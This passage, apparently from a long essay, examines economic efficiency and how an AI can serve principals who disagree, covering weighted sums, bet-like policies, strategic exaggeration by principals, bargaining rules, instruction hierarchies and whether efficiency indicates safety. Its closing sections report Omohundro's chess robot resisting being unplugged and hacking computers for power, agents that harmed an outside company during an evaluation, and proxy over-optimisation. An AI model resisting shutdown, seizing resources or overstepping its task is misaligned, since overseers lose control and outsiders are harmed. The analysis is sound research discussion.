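
Posner later put more emphasis on wealth as a means. Rules that encourage production and exchange give a society more resources for whatever its members care about, which could include medicine for Derek. A defender can add that a country where officials seize books will probably end up poorer. Both points are plausible, but anyone who makes them concedes that wealth is good for the sake of something else. If wealth matters because it makes people healthier, somebody has to check whether a particular rule does that, and a higher dollar total doesn't prove it.

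### Who owned it first

How much a person will pay for something depends on what they already own. Suppose a bottling company and a smallholder who relies on the water both want a spring, which is worth $50,000 to the company. If the smallholder owned the spring, she wouldn't sell it for less than $80,000, but if she had to buy it, she could pay only her savings of $20,000.

| First owner | Woman's valuation | Company's valuation | Who ends up with the spring |
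|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $20,000 | $50,000 | Company |
| Woman | $80,000 | $50,000 | Woman |

Heyne holds that a resource is being used efficiently if nobody is willing to pay more to divert it. Both outcomes satisfy this condition. A judge deciding who owns the spring therefore can't simply award it to the more efficient user, because the award itself determines which user is more efficient.

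Glick and Lozada, economists at the University of Utah, conclude that every definition of an efficiency improvement favours wealthy people or firms, in some cases because the definition depends on who owned what beforehand. Buchanan makes a similar point about laws in *Can the Illogic of Orthodox Economics Be Overcome By Being Comparative*. Economic theory doesn't determine which laws to hold fixed, and an economist who takes today's laws as the baseline has assumed that they are right, which doesn't help people debating whether to change them.

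In *Everything Is Both Efficient and Inefficient as a Matter of Economics*, Buchanan gives the example of wage theft. If a government lets employers underpay their staff, employers have more to spend and workers have less. Enforcing the law would increase demand for the things workers buy, and markets would settle at different prices and quantities. Each result is efficient given the enforcement policy behind it. Buchanan concludes that economic efficiency has no meaning, and he has suggested, somewhat cheekily, that people call whatever they like efficient.

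That conclusion is too strong, because the first owner makes a difference only if the company values the spring at between $20,000 and $80,000. If the spring were worth $500,000 to the company, the company would end up with it even if the woman owned it first, because she would gladly sell. An official can try several baselines and see whether the answer changes.

*A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* argues that measures which need a baseline can still be useful approximations. It also argues that critics who see a bias towards the rich overlook who pays for public projects. Suppose a city wants to build a park in a poor district and charge each resident $100, but each would pay only $60 for it. Valuing the park at the $150 that richer people would pay could justify building it, but would leave each resident $40 worse off by their own reckoning. If other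 taxpayers fund the park, however, the residents gain from it, and the low amount they would pay counts against them mainly because they are poor.

### Bromley's case against the test

Bromley, an agricultural economist, argued that the Kaldor–Hicks test is neither coherent nor objective. The economist Arnold Harberger had urged his profession to agree on efficiency and leave the distribution of income to others, much as a highway engineer leaves roadside scenery to others. Bromley replied that scenery has little to do with how to build a sound road, whereas the distribution of income affects prices, and prices affect which project has the highest value. An economist who leaves distribution out of the analysis therefore still relies on the existing one. Bromley had heard colleagues defend relying on it by saying that politicians would have changed the distribution if it were wrong. He found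 this odd because economists did not trust politicians on other subjects.

Even if the test never contradicted itself, telling a government to follow it would be a value judgement, and Bromley saw no sign that the public had agreed to it. He added that the word "efficient" biases the debate, since no decision-maker wants to be inefficient. He wanted economists to find out what the people affected by a policy are trying to achieve, describe who would gain and lose, and then work out the best means to the goals that decision-makers had set. Such an economist can be objective about the evidence without claiming that the goal is objective. This is close to Simon's position, and Dahl's question about whose goals an official adopts applies to both.

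The charge of incoherence depends on how often reversals and changes of baseline affect real decisions, and Bromley doesn't measure this. His point about objectivity doesn't depend on that frequency, because even if a test always gave the same answer, its users would still have to explain why the losers should accept it.

### Do the losers win next time?

One such reason is that governments make many decisions. If they approve every change that passes the test, a person who loses from one policy will probably gain from others, and most people should be better off overall.

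Suppose each person tosses a coin once for each policy, gaining $30 from that policy if they win the toss and losing $20 if they don't.

| Number of policies | Chance that a given person ends up worse off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.8% |

After 100 policies, the average person has gained $500. Someone who looked only at the first policy would miss how good the arrangement is. A person choosing rules in advance, without knowing which tosses she would win, might well vote for the arrangement.

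The result depends on the tosses being fair and independent. Someone who wins only 40 percent of the time breaks even on average, and someone who wins 30 percent of the time loses an average of $500 over the 100 policies. If officials measure gains by willingness to pay, poor people are likely to lose more often than others, because their losses count for little in the total. Some losses also come too late in life to make up. A man of seventy whose farm is flooded for a reservoir may not live to benefit from the next ten projects.

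### Adding utilities instead

Adding up utilities seems better than adding up dollars, since a dollar can be a meal to one person and hardly noticeable to another. Arthur Pigou and other early twentieth-century economists reasoned that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so taxing the rich to help the poor raises total utility, other things being equal. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Rothbard recounts Lionel Robbins's objection that this compares one person's utility with another's, which involves an ethical judgement. Rothbard, who also refused to add up social costs, agreed that nobody could make such comparisons scientifically.

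In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people, partly with the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. Counting each person's smallest noticeable step as one unit puts everyone's utility on a common scale. People do make rough comparisons in daily life, as when a parent with one sandwich decides which child is hungrier. But treating all the steps as equal is a further choice. If Ann can notice a hundred steps between misery and bliss and Ben only ten, the rule gives Ann's whole range ten times the weight of Ben's.

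For the farm and the town that wants water, the choice of scale determines which plan the AI picks. Here are the total scores when the AI adds the utilities as they stand and when it first doubles one principal's scale.

| | P | Q | R | S | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm + town | 10 | 12 | 11 | 8 | Q |
| Farm's scale doubled | 20 | 19 | 13 | 12 | P |
| Town's scale doubled | 10 | 17 | 20 | 12 | R |

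Doubling a principal's scale has the same effect on the sum as doubling its weight. Money is one way to set the scales. Suppose the farm would pay $2,000 for each of its points and the town would pay $1,000. Adding their bids then gives the second row of the table, in thousands of dollars, and the AI picks P. It would pick P whether the farm needed the water more or just had more money.

An operator might try to avoid favouritism by rescaling each principal's scores so that its worst plan gets 0 and its best gets 10. With the four plans, P and R then total 10, Q about 11.8 and S about 6.9, so the AI picks Q. Now suppose somebody adds a fifth plan that nobody wants. It floods the fields, and the farm would score it at −10 on its old scale and the town at 0. The farm's new scale has to cover a much wider range, so the differences among its scores for the original plans shrink. Q's total rises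 to about 14.1 and R's to 16, and the AI switches to R. Unlike some bargaining rules, a sum always depends on the scales used.

If the town's council wants the farm to fail, the scales matter even more. Let the council's utility be −*F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) is the farm's, and let the AI multiply the farm's score by *a* and the council's by *b*. The total for plan *x* is then

*aF*(*x*) − *bF*(*x*) = (*a* − *b*)*F*(*x*).

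If *a* and *b* are equal, every plan scores zero, and the AI has no reason to prefer any of them. Otherwise, it ranks the plans exactly as the farm does if *a* is larger, or exactly as the council does if *b* is larger. Compensation doesn't help either, because the farm can't buy this council's consent, except perhaps at a price that would bankrupt the farm.

Before the AI can compute one efficiency score for the reservoir, the operator has to set an exchange rate between the farm's points and the town's. If she bases the rate on how much money each side bids, she also has to settle who owns the water at the start, since that affects what each side can bid. She can't work out the rate or the ownership from the two sides' points.

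## How can one AI agent act for principals who disagree?

An AI can run the reservoir without anyone setting an exchange rate between the farm's points and the town's. But if it never misses a chance to help both, it will choose as if it had one. This follows from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which applies when the principals agree about the facts.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state the theorem for an agent that follows a policy, meaning a rule for what to do after anything the agent might observe. Suppose the principals hold the same beliefs about where each policy would lead, and the agent may choose between policies at random. Then every Pareto-efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, for some fixed set of weights. (An expected utility is an average over the possible outcomes that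 counts each one by its probability.) For the farm and the town, the sum is

*w* × E[*F*] + (1 − *w*) × E[*T*],

where E[*F*] and E[*T*] are their expected utilities and *w* is again the farm's weight.

The proof is easiest to see on a graph where each plan is a point, with the farm's score on the horizontal axis and the town's on the vertical axis. Coin tosses between plans fill in the straight lines that join the points, so the outer edge runs from P to Q to R without bending inward. For any policy on that edge, a straight line can be drawn through its point with no other policy beyond the line. The slope of that line gives the weights. An even chance of P or Q, for example, gives the farm an average of 8.5 and the town 2.5, and no policy has a higher weighted sum when the farm's weight is 5/8.

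The theorem doesn't determine what *w* should be. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) observes that choosing a point on the Pareto frontier is the same as deciding what is fair.

### A bet about a cake

Principals who disagree about what to do often disagree about the facts as well. Critch and Russell found that in this case, an efficient agent can no longer give each principal's goals a fixed weight.

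In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they haven't seen yet. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure it is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green.

The robot could simply cut the cake in half, which gives each of them 20. Or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By her own beliefs, Alice then expects

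0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

and Bob expects 27 by his. Both prefer this bet to an even split.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. The cake's colour doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys eating it, so the robot scores each option the same whether the cake is red or green. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). The robot will give Alice all of a red cake only if *r* is at least 2/3, and give Bob all of a green one only if *r* is at most 1/3, so no single weight satisfies both conditions.

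### How observations shift the weights

Critch and Russell proved that an efficient agent for principals with different beliefs must use each principal's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that principal. It must also multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent has since observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90 percent of the total weight, which is more than 2/3, so she gets the cake.

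The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the formula for updating confidence in a theory when new evidence comes in, but here the evidence changes how much each principal's interests count. If a principal gave no chance to something that then happens, their weight drops to zero and can never recover.

The effect can be large even when the disagreement is mild. Suppose the reservoir's AI will watch the weather for 20 weeks and then choose a plan for the following year. The farm thinks each week has a 60 percent chance of being dry, regardless of earlier weeks, and the town thinks the chance is 40 percent. The weather doesn't affect how either scores the plans. Their weights start equal. Each dry week multiplies the ratio of the farm's weight to the town's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each wet week divides it by 1.5.

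| Dry weeks out of 20 | Farm's weight | Plan with the highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.04 | R |
| 9 | 0.31 | R |
| 10 | 0.50 | Q |
| 11 | 0.69 | P |
| 14 | 0.96 | P |

Before the 20 weeks begin, both principals like this policy. The farm's forecast gives it an expected score of about 8.6, compared with 7 if the AI simply ran Q. The town's forecast gives it about 7.4, compared with 5. But if 11 of the weeks turn out dry, the AI runs P, and the town gets nothing for a year. If the AI kept adjusting the weights for several years, the principal with the better forecasts would probably end up with nearly all of the weight. An agent can therefore follow a policy that both principals consider efficient on the first day and later serve only one of them.

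### Agreement based on contradictory beliefs

Alice and Bob both want the bet, but their reasons can't both be right. Critics call this kind of agreement spurious. Alice would gain from the bet on average only if the chance of a red cake is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. Whatever the real chance is, at least one of them would do better on average with half a cake.

The bet on the weather has the same flaw. If the real chance of a dry week is 50 percent, the farm can expect about 6.2 on average and the town about 4.6, both worse than under Q. Whatever the real chance is, the bet amounts to a lottery among P, Q and R, and no such lottery is better than Q for both principals.

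Alice and Bob would stop agreeing if they learned the true odds. Prude and Lewd also agreed for different reasons, but their agreement didn't depend on either of them being mistaken.

Critch and Russell's model contains a partial answer. They assume that each principal knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their own mind, so Alice isn't betting out of ignorance of Bob's view. People are usually free to make bets like this. Critch and Russell mention two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, and hardly anyone would want a third person to stop them.

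Refusing the bet also has drawbacks. To refuse it because it is bad for somebody, the robot needs a view about the colour of the cake, or at least a rule for overriding what both owners have asked for. If it assumes a 50 percent chance that the cake is red, it will split the cake, and each owner will expect 20 instead of the 27 they could have expected. With more at stake, they might then decide not to share a robot. Critch and Russell want shared AI systems to be attractive because they fear that nations which can't agree on a joint system will race to build separate ones.

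An operator could compromise by allowing a bet only if there is a single belief under which it would benefit everyone. This rules out the bets on the cake and the weather but still allows the AI to repair the leaks. The rule seems sensible for a town's water supply, where residents who never made a forecast may bear the losses, but fussy for a cake. In either case, the operator has to choose between protecting people from their own overconfidence and giving them what they ask for.

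Critch and Russell note that a contract like this works only if the principals still honour it once the implicit bets are settled. After the eleventh dry week, for example, the town has good reason to ask for a new AI.

### Why principals exaggerate

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's goals and beliefs. In practice, the AI has to learn the principals' goals from what they say and do, and the principals know that their answers will affect the plan.

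*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies how a robot can act for several people who want different things. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot acts for one person but doesn't know at first what that person wants. Since the robot is trying to help, the person has good reason to show it their real goals. But a robot with several principals tries to maximise some combination of their utilities, usually the sum, while each principal wants as much as possible for themselves.

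Suppose the reservoir's AI adds up the scores that the farm and the town report. If both are honest, Q wins with 12 points. But if the town reports only 3 points for Q instead of its true 5, Q's total falls to 10. R still has 11, so the AI chooses R, which gives the town 9 points instead of 5.

The farm can do the same. If each principal gives its favourite plan 10 points and every other plan 0, P and R tie at 10 and Q gets 0. If the AI then tosses a coin between P and R, the farm gets a true average of 6 and the town 4.5, which is less than each would have got if both had been honest.

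An AI that learns by watching is open to the same trick. Suppose two flatmates share a heating system that observes the temperature each of them chooses and sets the average. One likes 18 degrees and the other likes 22, so if both choose honestly, the system sets 20. If the second flatmate pretends to like 26, the average becomes 22, the temperature she wanted.

In a follow-up later that year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a common method of learning from demonstrations has this weakness. The method infers goals that would explain the average of everyone's behaviour, so a strategic person can calculate how much to exaggerate their own behaviour to pull the average where they want it. A computer can find the best false demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent this manipulation.

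The July paper tested the idea in a small simulated grid world with two humans and a robot. The second human did best by demonstrating her real preferences when the two humans wanted similar things, but she did better with a false demonstration when they wanted different things. The experiment used a program to find the best strategy, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how often real people would act on it.

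The December paper also gives a real-world example. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from the messages people sent it on Twitter. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending a very large number of messages and partly by making them very extreme. A minority can use both methods to move an average towards its own views.

### Why no simple rule makes everyone honest

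A designer might look for a rule under which honesty is always each principal's best strategy, whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who also worked on Prude and Lewd's contract, proved in 1973 that such rules are very limited. Fickinger and colleagues applied his theorem to a robot that learns from several people. If the people care mainly about what the robot does later, and the rule has to work for all possible preferences without using chance, only two kinds of rule make honesty safe:

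- rules that restrict the robot to two possible outcomes
- rules that let one person decide

If the AI considers only P and R, neither principal can gain by lying about Q, but nobody will ever get Q. If the farm decides everything, the town has no reason to lie because its answers have no effect. Rules that use chance can do only a little more, such as letting the AI draw lots to decide who chooses.

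*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that developers commonly use to train language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that a single dishonest labeller can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, one labeller disagrees strongly with all the others and pretends to care a great deal about a feature of the outputs that matters to nobody.

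They also proved that with *k* labellers, any method under which nobody can ever gain by lying will sometimes achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average utility. For example, suppose that one of ten labellers decides everything, so nobody can gain by lying. One output is worth 1 to him and nothing to the other nine, while another is worth 0.99 to all ten. He picks the first, so the average utility is 0.1 instead of 0.99.

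These are worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that does better under extra assumptions. It estimates what each labeller wants, allows for the uncertainty in those estimates, and takes the median instead of the mean. If three flatmates like 18, 20 and 22 degrees, the median is 20, and it stays at 20 if the third claims to like 30. The method removes most of the incentive to lie, and with enough labellers and enough data from each, its results approach the best possible. But it relies on the model being able to adjust each relevant feature of its behaviour independently, which a fixed water supply doesn't allow. It also helps little with only two principals, because the median of two numbers is their average.

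### Making dishonesty costly

Another approach is to make people experience the outcomes they demonstrate while the system is learning. If the flatmate who pretends to like 26 degrees has to sit in a room at that temperature, she may decide that the lie isn't worth the discomfort.

Fickinger and colleagues proved that people will be honest if they care enough about the immediate results of what they demonstrate, compared with what the robot does afterwards. Caring less about those immediate results can still reduce the incentive to be dishonest. In the December paper, three people vote on three options, and the option with the most votes wins. If votes affect only the group's result, a third of the possible sets of utilities give a voter some reason to vote dishonestly. If each voter also receives the option they vote for, and cares about that as much as about the group's result, the share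 falls to a ninth.

Honest demonstrations can still leave out what the AI most needs to know. If the operator lets each principal run the reservoir for a month, the farm will run P and the town will run R. Nobody will run Q, although it has the highest total. The July paper proves that a robot that sees only each person's favourite option can keep choosing badly for the group for as long as it operates.

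The paper proposes letting people choose repeatedly but carrying out a given choice only the first time a person makes it. The farm would pick P, Q, S and R, in that order, which gives the AI its whole ranking. The AI still wouldn't know whether the farm prefers P to Q by a little or a lot. Fickinger and colleagues put an upper limit on the resulting loss, but the limit gets weaker as the number of options grows.

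Designers can therefore make lying less attractive, but someone must still decide how to combine the principals' goals once the AI knows them. Two kinds of rule specify how to combine them.

### Bargaining from a fallback

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known bargaining rule in 1950. It starts from each party's fallback, which is what that party gets if there is no agreement. If the farm's fallback is *f* and the town's is *t*, the rule considers only plans that leave neither party below its fallback, and picks the plan *x* with the highest product of gains:

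(*F*(*x*) − *f*) × (*T*(*x*) − *t*).

Suppose the AI shuts the valves if there is no agreement, and both principals get 0. Then Q has the highest product. But if an old well would give the town a score of 4 without an agreement, R has the highest product.

| Plan | Fallback (0, 0) | Fallback (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 × 0 = 0 | Town falls below its fallback |
| Q | 7 × 5 = 35 | 7 × 1 = 7 |
| R | 2 × 9 = 18 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
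| S | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 0 = 0 |

Nothing about the plans has changed between the two columns. The town does better in the second because it can more easily walk away. (If the AI may also choose at random, the rule picks a mixture of Q and R in both cases. The chance of R rises from 7.5 percent with the first fallback to 57.5 percent with the second.)

Unlike weighted sums, the Nash rule gives the same ranking whatever scale each party uses for its scores. If the town doubles all its scores, including its fallback, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same. Nash proved that, when the parties can use lotteries, his is the only rule whose outcome always meets four conditions. The outcome is efficient, it doesn't depend on the choice of scales, it treats the parties alike when their situations are alike, and it doesn't change if somebody removes an option that wasn't chosen.

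The rule still contains value choices, even though these conditions sound modest. It counts doubling one party's gain as exactly making up for halving the other's, which a person who cares most about the worst-off party would reject. It also treats the fallback as a fair starting point. That may seem right if the town dug the well with its own money, but if the town took the well from the farm by force, the rule gives it a better deal because of the theft.

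Threats can have the same effect. Suppose the town could flood the farm's fields if the talks failed, leaving the farm at −10 and the town at 0. The products are then 0 for P, 17 × 5 = 85 for Q, 12 × 9 = 108 for R and 14 × 4 = 56 for S. The AI picks R without the town having to carry out its threat. An operator can exclude threats, but then she has to specify what the fallback would have been without them.

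When two parties consider sharing an AI, the fallback may be for each to have its own. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the examples of a couple who buy a domestic robot and two nations that consider building a very powerful system together. If they can't agree, the couple may end up with separate robots that come into conflict, and the nations may end up in an arms race. A nation that expects to win such a race has a strong fallback, so the Nash rule would give it more influence over the joint system.

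The rule is no help if the goals are completely opposed, because no plan can then improve on both parties' fallbacks.

### Ranking the principals

An AI can also rank its principals and side with the higher-ranked one whenever they conflict. If the farm ranks first, the AI runs P, even though switching to Q would lower the farm's score by 3 points and raise the town's from 0 to 5. The AI considers the town's wishes only when the farm has no preference.

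Ranking the principals is simple, and it gives the lower-ranked one no reason to exaggerate, since doing so wouldn't change the order. In Gibbard's terms, it is a rule that lets one person decide. Choosing the order is a value judgment that somebody has to justify.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions to settle conflicts between them. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the university UCSF, lists the levels as root, system, developer (a person or business that builds products on OpenAI's models) and user.

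If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse because a hard safety rule outranks the request. If a user asks the model to roast them, it should generally do so, because the policy against abuse is a default with less authority than the user's request.

This ranks only instructions, not everything a principal might want, so it is much milder than always running P for the farm. OpenAI describes the hard rules as mostly prohibitions. Where no higher-level instruction applies, the user gets what they ask for, and the *Model Spec* lists freedom for users and developers among its aims. At the reservoir, an operator could order the AI never to let the town's tank fall below a week's supply and leave every other decision to the farm.

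The ranking still reflects a judgement about who should have the last word. The blogger thezvi noticed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version had moved all its rules inside the chain of command, so that whoever holds the top level can change the others. A company has good reasons to keep that power, which lets it forbid help with bombs, because it is accountable for what its models do. But a user who disagrees with one of the company's limits can't use the ranking to settle the argument, because the company wrote it.

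Someone also has to decide who counts as a principal before anyone can rank them. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) study agents that work for one person while talking to someone else, such as a vendor. They point out that "help whoever you are talking to" is the wrong objective for such an agent, because the vendor may press it for information or concessions. They tested 13 frontier models and found a sharp split in loyalty.

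A ranking of levels also doesn't settle a conflict between two principals on the same level. If the farm and the town are both users, the AI needs another rule. The same problem arises when people with no common superior each have their own agent. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for such agents, allows three ways to end a dispute: mutual agreement, an arbitration policy accepted in advance, or an arbiter.

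### How well models follow a ranking

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's suite of tests for how well models follow the *Model Spec*. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where several users with different levels of authority give instructions to one model, which is closer to the reservoir case.

One study tested 26 models in simulated offices. In one task, a chief executive might tell the model to stop developing a new product and draft an announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue and post updates on the engineer's personal blog. The model has to decide which instructions to accept and then carry them out. In another task, the model guards confidential information such as a salary database. It should answer the head of human resources and refuse the engineer, even if the engineer claims to have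 permission.

The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models. In the first column, a model loses points both for accepting instructions it should have refused and for refusing instructions it should have accepted.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
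| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 95.9 | 57.9 |

The best models nearly always identified whose instructions to follow, but they carried them out less reliably when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 percent with compatible requests to 86.8 percent with conflicting ones, and Claude-Haiku-4.5's fell from 86 to 62 percent.

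The database task shows how one score can hide a conflict between principals. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked a secret, but it often failed to give people answers they had a right to. It would look nearly perfect to someone who judged it by privacy alone, but not to a head of human resources who needed those answers. Some models also protected privacy less well as conversations grew longer. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

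Yang and colleagues tested models with invented users and offices and one fixed order of authority, so the results don't show how a model would behave if the order itself were in dispute. They stress that they chose this hierarchy for the test and aren't recommending it. They think that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that is based on things like ownership and consent and that outsiders can check. They also think users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They describe the problem mathematically as a weighted sum with limits on what the agent may do, and the weights have to be supplied from outside.

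## Can an AI's efficiency serve as a test of its safety?

Whatever rule the farm and the town adopt for sharing an AI, they will also want to know that it won't flood the valley. Disasters are wasteful, so people may take efficiency as a sign that an AI is safe, meaning that it won't seriously harm its principals or anybody else. This idea could mean at least four things:

- A safe AI spends little on its task.
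- A safe AI does nothing beyond its task.
- A safe AI avoids costly conflict.
- A safe AI makes only Pareto improvements.

Any of these would be useful as a test only if dangerous systems usually failed it.

### Spending little

Dangerous systems may well be frugal. As the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), advanced AI systems of almost any design will have certain "drives" unless somebody counteracts them. One of these is a drive to use resources efficiently. The reasoning is short:

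1. An agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Most goals take resources, such as energy, money or computing time.
3. Whatever the agent wastes could have served the goal.
4. So the agent has a reason to reduce waste, whatever its goal is.

Omohundro made the last point in a lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), where he said of such a system, "I don't care what the goal is". He also expected agents to improve their efficiency early, because they do the work of an improvement once and benefit from it for as long as they run.

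*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds a rule for dividing resources within a system. The system should move money to the parts where the last dollar spent serves its goal best, until the last dollar serves the goal equally well in every part. This rule could help a children's hospital divide its budget between nurses and scanners, or a gang of burglars divide its budget between vans and crowbars.

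Suppose an inspector thinks one in ten AI systems has dangerous goals. If 95 percent of the dangerous systems and 95 percent of the others are efficient, a system found to be efficient still has a one in ten chance of being dangerous.

An efficient agent can also use a lot of resources in total. An agent that halves the resources it uses per chess game can play twice as many games, and Omohundro thought agents would try to acquire more resources as well as save the ones they had. An operator who wants the AI to use little has to set a limit. A $50 limit restricts what a dangerous AI can do, but it restricts a wasteful one even more.

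Unexpected use of computing time can still be a useful warning. If scheduling the water normally takes one hour of computing time and one night it takes forty, the operator should find out what the other thirty-nine hours were for. Normal use is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since some harmful acts, such as opening the wrong valve, take almost no computing time.

### More competence for one side

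By Rothbard's reversal, a more skilful agent does more harm to anyone whose goals oppose its principal's. Suppose the farm's agent picks the best of *n* plans for the farm. If each plan's score for the farm is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the best one scores 10*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. The table compares the scores for the farm, the council that wants it to fail, and a village that scores the plans from 0 to 10 for reasons unrelated to the farm.

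| Plans examined | Farm | Hostile council | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | −8 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | −9 | 5 |

Few people will sympathize with this council, but the same reasoning applies when a stalker uses an agent to find a woman. As the agent becomes more skilled, she is in more danger, even if it uses no more electricity.

### When friction protects people

It may therefore seem wise to slow AI systems down with delays, fees or paperwork. Such friction can protect people if it gives somebody time to notice a mistake and stop it. Suppose the reservoir's AI must give a day's notice before it opens the main sluice, and each delay costs $100 in lost crops. One opening in 200 would be a mistake that causes $50,000 of flood damage. If the engineers who read the notices catch half of these mistakes, the delay saves an average of

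0.5 × $50,000 ÷ 200 = $125

per opening, which is more than it costs. If the engineers skim the notices and catch only one mistake in ten, the saving falls to $25, and the farm would do better without the delay.

Friction can also protect people when it mostly affects harmful uses. If a stalker has to search ten thousand photographs by hand, he may give up, whereas someone looking for an old friend can usually ask around.

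In other cases, friction only wastes resources. Delaying a repair that both principals want wastes water and protects neither of them. A fee for using the AI may stop a smallholder from checking her irrigation but barely affect a company that plans to drain the marsh. An operator therefore has to ask which actions the friction prevents and whether anyone will use the extra time.

### Doing nothing beyond the task

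An AI that does only its task sounds safer than one that merely uses few resources, but it is hard to specify what the task includes. Omohundro's example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, since it would then win no more games, and a reason to break into other people's computers, since more computing power would help it win. Both acts are part of its task if the task includes anything that helps it win chess games. The task could instead include only the methods that the robot's owners had in mind, which would rule out both acts, but then somebody has to describe those methods to the robot.

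METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on agents that harmed an outside company while pursuing the goal of an evaluation.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) is sceptical about Omohundro's argument. An ordinary chess program is a good example for sceptics because it searches only through legal chess moves. However long it runs, it won't consider stopping someone from unplugging it.

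Omohundro's argument applies to systems that can consider a wider range of actions than the chess program can, and can predict how those actions would affect their goals. People give an AI agent such a range when they let it browse the web and run its own code. The chess program is harmless in this respect because it has few options, and it would be just as harmless if it were very inefficient.

### Optimising an incomplete measure

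Even an AI that keeps to its task can do damage if the task leaves out something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, gave an early formal account of when this happens. In their model, a person relies on a robot to change the world:

- A list of attributes describes the state of the world. The person values every attribute and always prefers more of each.
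- Physical limits mean that the robot can't keep raising one attribute forever without lowering another.
- The person gives the robot a proxy, a score that depends on some of the attributes but not all of them.
- The robot raises the proxy as far as the physical limits allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that any fixed proxy of this kind eventually makes the person worse off by an arbitrarily large amount under two conditions. Changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. They also showed that some incomplete proxies escape this result if the first condition fails.

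A small example meets both conditions. Suppose a farm can divide 10 units of nutrients between this year's crops, *c*, and the soil, *k*. The farmer's utility is ln *c* + ln *k*, but the AI's proxy for this utility includes only crops.

| Crops | Soil | Farmer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 |

No row wastes any nutrients, and by the AI's measure, the last row is the most efficient farm in the table. The farmer also benefits at first, so a trial that stopped at 5 units of crops would have made the AI look both efficient and safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a similar rise and fall for a website that recommends content based on advertising revenue and quality of engagement but ignores content variety and community well-being.

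One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is close to the idea that a safe AI does nothing beyond its task. The AI must leave every attribute omitted from its proxy unchanged, so any rise in a suitable proxy is a real gain for the person. If a farm starts with 2 units in the crops, 5 in the soil and 3 lying idle, the AI can put the idle units into the crops. But if the farm starts with 2 in the crops and 8 in the soil, the AI can do nothing, although the farmer would like it to move some from the soil to the crops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is hard to tell an AI to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

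Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for the person to check on the robot regularly and either give it a new proxy or switch it off. On its own, this doesn't guarantee any benefit, because the robot might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. So they assume the robot is "efficient", meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to raise the proxy and uses everything this frees to do so.

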